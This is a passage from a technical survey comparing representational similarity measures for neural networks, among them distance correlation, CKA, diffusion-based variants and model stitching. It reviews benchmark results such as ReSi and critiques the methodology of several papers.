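Distance correlation scores correlate moderately well with the language models' outputs but less reliably with their accuracy, where the correlation is 0.49 for SmolLM2 and −0.10 for BERT. On ImageNet100, the scores' correlations with accuracy differences range from −0.26 to 0.31.

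Accuracy is a crude measure of how a network behaves, because two networks that each misclassify a tenth of the images have the same accuracy even if they have no errors in common. The differences in accuracy between runs may also be too small to measure well. The ImageNet100 test uses 5,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a network that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

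The weak results for image networks' outputs need another explanation. It may be that the ten networks, which share a design and training data, all differ from one another by about the same amount, which would leave little to rank. Correlations near 1 are also unlikely for language models, because with two labels a linear classifier's probabilities depend on a single direction in the layer it takes as input, while both scores compare the whole layer.

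Chance also has a large effect on these numbers. If the 45 pairs were independent, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The true standard deviation is probably larger because each network appears in nine pairs, so one unusual network can shift all nine. The gap between 0.48 and 0.51 on BERT is therefore not meaningful by itself. A permutation null would help here too, and one could build it by shuffling which network's outputs go with which network's representations and recomputing the correlation.

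Width and sample size matter less in this test than in comparisons between models of different sizes, because all ten networks have the same width and receive the same inputs, so their chance levels should be similar. Using distance correlation or its square also makes no difference, since both rank the pairs in the same order.

In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues recommend different measures for different types of data. They recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity (a close relative of mutual k-nearest neighbours) for image networks, and neighbour-based measures in general for graphs. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

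### Several scales and several layers

Khandait and Gerken try to improve on these results with diffusion geometry, which studies a dataset by imagining a random walk among its points. Let A be a layer's centred distance matrix for n inputs. They turn it into a table of probabilities,

$$P=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha A,$$

where the first term is a matrix whose entries are all 1/n, and α is small enough to keep every entry of P non-negative. Each row sums to 1, so the entries can serve as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. Centring P removes the first term, and normalising the score cancels α, so comparing two such tables gives ordinary squared distance correlation.

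Khandait and Gerken's multi-scale version compares $P^t$, the probabilities after t steps. Because the rows and columns of A sum to zero, $P^t$ is $\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha^tA^t$. The t-step score is therefore the usual formula applied to powers of the centred distance matrices, which increases the relative weight of the strongest patterns. In toy network A, the three patterns have weights of 6.47, 2.47 and 1.53. Two steps square these to 41.9, 6.1 and 2.3, and the squared score between A and D falls from 0.68 to 0.29. On ReSi, they combine two-thirds of the ordinary score with one-third of the two-step score, and the results usually change little.

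Their other version fuses several layers of one network by multiplying the layers' tables, a method called alternating diffusion. Apart from the constant term and a scale factor, the result is the product of the centred distance matrices. If the layers share the same patterns, a pattern strong in all of them dominates, and one missing from any layer disappears. Khandait and Gerken fuse at most eight layers, because with more the product approaches a table of equal probabilities and rounding errors outweigh the remaining differences.

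The best result is on SmolLM2, where the correlation with output differences rises from 0.57 to 0.74, the highest of any measure on that task. The next table shows it with the other language results for the same test. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Dataset and model | CKA | Distance correlation | Multi-scale version | Fused version |
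| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| SST-2, ALBERT | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| SST-2, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| MNLI, ALBERT | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| MNLI, SmolLM2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.34 |

Fusing layers helps in one of six cases. The same four layers of SmolLM2 that gave 0.74 give −0.34 on MNLI. But ordinary distance correlation outperforms CKA in all six rows, by small margins. That consistency is better evidence than any single row.

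The fused version raises the correlation with accuracy differences from −0.10 to 0.25 for BERT on SST-2 and from −0.21 to 0.19 for VGG-19. It lowers the correlation from 0.56 to 0.18 for ALBERT on SST-2 and from 0.31 to 0.17 for ResNet-18. Khandait and Gerken call their results on graphs mixed.

The choice of layers may also exaggerate how well the fused scores perform. Khandait and Gerken chose different layers for different tests and architectures, and they report that widely spaced layers worked best for accuracy and the deepest ones for outputs. If they chose after seeing the results, they tried the fused version several times on each task, while the 24 older measures used one fixed layer. Choosing the layers on one dataset and testing them on another would show whether this inflated the results.

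Multi-scale distance correlation's score on BERT's shortcut test looks suspiciously high. It is 1.00, while ordinary distance correlation scores 0.39, even though the ordinary score makes up two-thirds of the multi-scale one. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, an existing measure that Khandait and Gerken added to the comparison, also scores 1.00, but none of the 24 measures in the original benchmark exceeds 0.64. A difference in how the two teams ran the test might explain the gap between the new scores and the original ones better than the measures themselves do.

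Khandait and Gerken also tried Ding and colleagues' hardest task, using a fused version of CKA rather than distance correlation. The rank correlation was 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, compared with previous bests of 0.24 and 0.12. (Their table appears to swap the labels of two kinds of rank correlation, so these figures follow the labels in the original paper.) The comparison favours the fused score, because it combines all eight layers before computing one correlation, while the older figures are averages of eight correlations, one per layer. Combining noisy scores usually improves a correlation, so a fairer baseline would average the ordinary CKA scores over the layers first.

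### Trained and untrained networks

The benchmarks above mostly compare networks that differ in small ways. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) instead compared 19 image networks of many designs, including untrained versions of four of them. For each of 20 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on every network's representation. They then measured how closely the classifiers' output scores matched, whether they confused the same classes and whether they got the same images right.

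The statistic d′ measures how well a similarity score separates trained from untrained networks. It is the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average between groups, divided by the scores' spread. Procrustes distance had a d′ of 3.73, but mean canonical correlation had only 0.57. Linear predictivity, which measures how well linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's, had 0.55. Regression is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's activations from a trained one's, so it hardly distinguishes the two.

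Bo and colleagues also correlated each measure's table of similarities between networks with the table of behavioural agreement:

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.22 |

The measures at the top of the table preserve the overall geometry of a representation, and those at the bottom permit any linear map. This supports using the stricter standard of sameness when a score is meant to track behaviour. However, the table includes both trained and untrained networks, which behave very differently, so a measure that only separated these two groups would already correlate with behaviour. Recomputing the table with trained networks alone would show how much of the correlation remains.

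The same point may explain why CKA does well here and poorly on ImageNet100 in ReSi. It detects the large difference between a trained and an untrained network, but not the small differences between two training runs. Bo and colleagues did not test distance correlation, but it also preserves geometry, so it would probably do about as well as CKA.

A more focused alternative compares only the part of a representation that a task needs. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei take two classes, such as cats and dogs, and find the direction in each network that best separates them. They then correlate the images' positions along the two directions, separately for each class, so that agreement about the class labels alone does not raise the score. In a test on 43 image networks, the average correlation with recordings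 from monkeys' visual cortex was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between two monkeys, and more accurate networks resembled the monkeys less. The score doesn't cover features that the chosen task doesn't use.

### Stitching two networks together

All these tests observe networks without changing them. Model stitching intervenes by feeding one network's activations into another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, a 2024 paper, traces the method to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. A researcher takes the early layers of one network, up to layer l, and the later layers of another, after layer l′, and trains a small connecting layer T between them:

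$$\tilde f(x)=f'_{>l'}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big).$$

The original networks stay fixed. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as the second network, the first network's representation contains what the second network's later layers need, in a form that T can convert.

The stitching map T is usually a linear map plus a constant, so stitching ignores many of the same differences as mean canonical correlation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that similarity scores such as CKA do not reliably indicate how well a stitched network performs, and that CKA can vary among stitches that perform well.

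Good performance by the stitched network does not show that the representations match. Suppose the first network's early layers already separate cats from dogs. T can then map every cat near one point that the second network labels "cat", and every dog near another that it labels "dog". The stitched network classifies perfectly, even if T discards everything else about the pictures and the second network never produces such activations itself.

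Experiments suggest that something like this happens. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues connected layers at different depths of small ResNets. Stitching worked well when the first network's layer came later than the second's, even if the two were far apart. A late layer has already done most of the classification, so T may only need to produce activations that lead the second network to the right label. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise found that stitches trained for accuracy can produce activations far outside the second network's normal range and fail to identify which layers correspond.

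That paper recommends direct matching instead. The researcher fits T to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the second network's activations for the same inputs, then measures the stitched network's accuracy. For a linear T, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Fitting T this way also avoids the random variation, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, that can arise when researchers train T by other means. The accuracy check is still useful because T could reproduce 99% of the variance and miss a low-variance direction that the output depends on.

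*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also objects that accuracy tests only what happens after the stitch. The networks may still differ in which inputs they treat as the same. For example, one might ignore a picture's background while the other responds to it. If the test pictures all have ordinary backgrounds, the stitched network's accuracy would not reveal this difference.

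Failure also has several possible causes. The first network may lack the necessary information, it may hold that information in a form that a linear T can't convert, or T may be poorly trained. Stitching a network to a copy of itself at the same layer helps rule out poor training, because a perfect T exists in that case.

### Measures missing from the benchmarks

Of the three measures from probability and statistics, only distance correlation appears in these benchmarks, and only in ReSi and in Khandait and Gerken's work, which is based on ReSi. Ding and colleagues, ReSi, and Bo and colleagues do not test KL divergence or mutual information as measures of representational similarity. ReSi uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure differences in outputs, and Bo and colleagues use its square root to compare patterns of errors, but both use it as part of the standard against which they judge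 similarity measures.

Exact mutual information would fail ReSi's tests because all 45 pairs would normally get the same score, log n, and identical scores can't correlate with anything. Adding noise would break the ties, but the ranking would then partly depend on the noise level.

KL divergence between fitted Gaussians would probably do badly on networks trained from different random starts, because their units do not line up. It might do better on ReSi's ALBERT and SmolLM2 models, because the ten fine-tuned copies of each start from the same pretrained network, so unit j probably still has a similar role in every copy. KL divergence over triplets would work for all the architectures, with the same temperatures and triplets for every pair. ReSi's models and code are public, so researchers could run both tests without training new networks.
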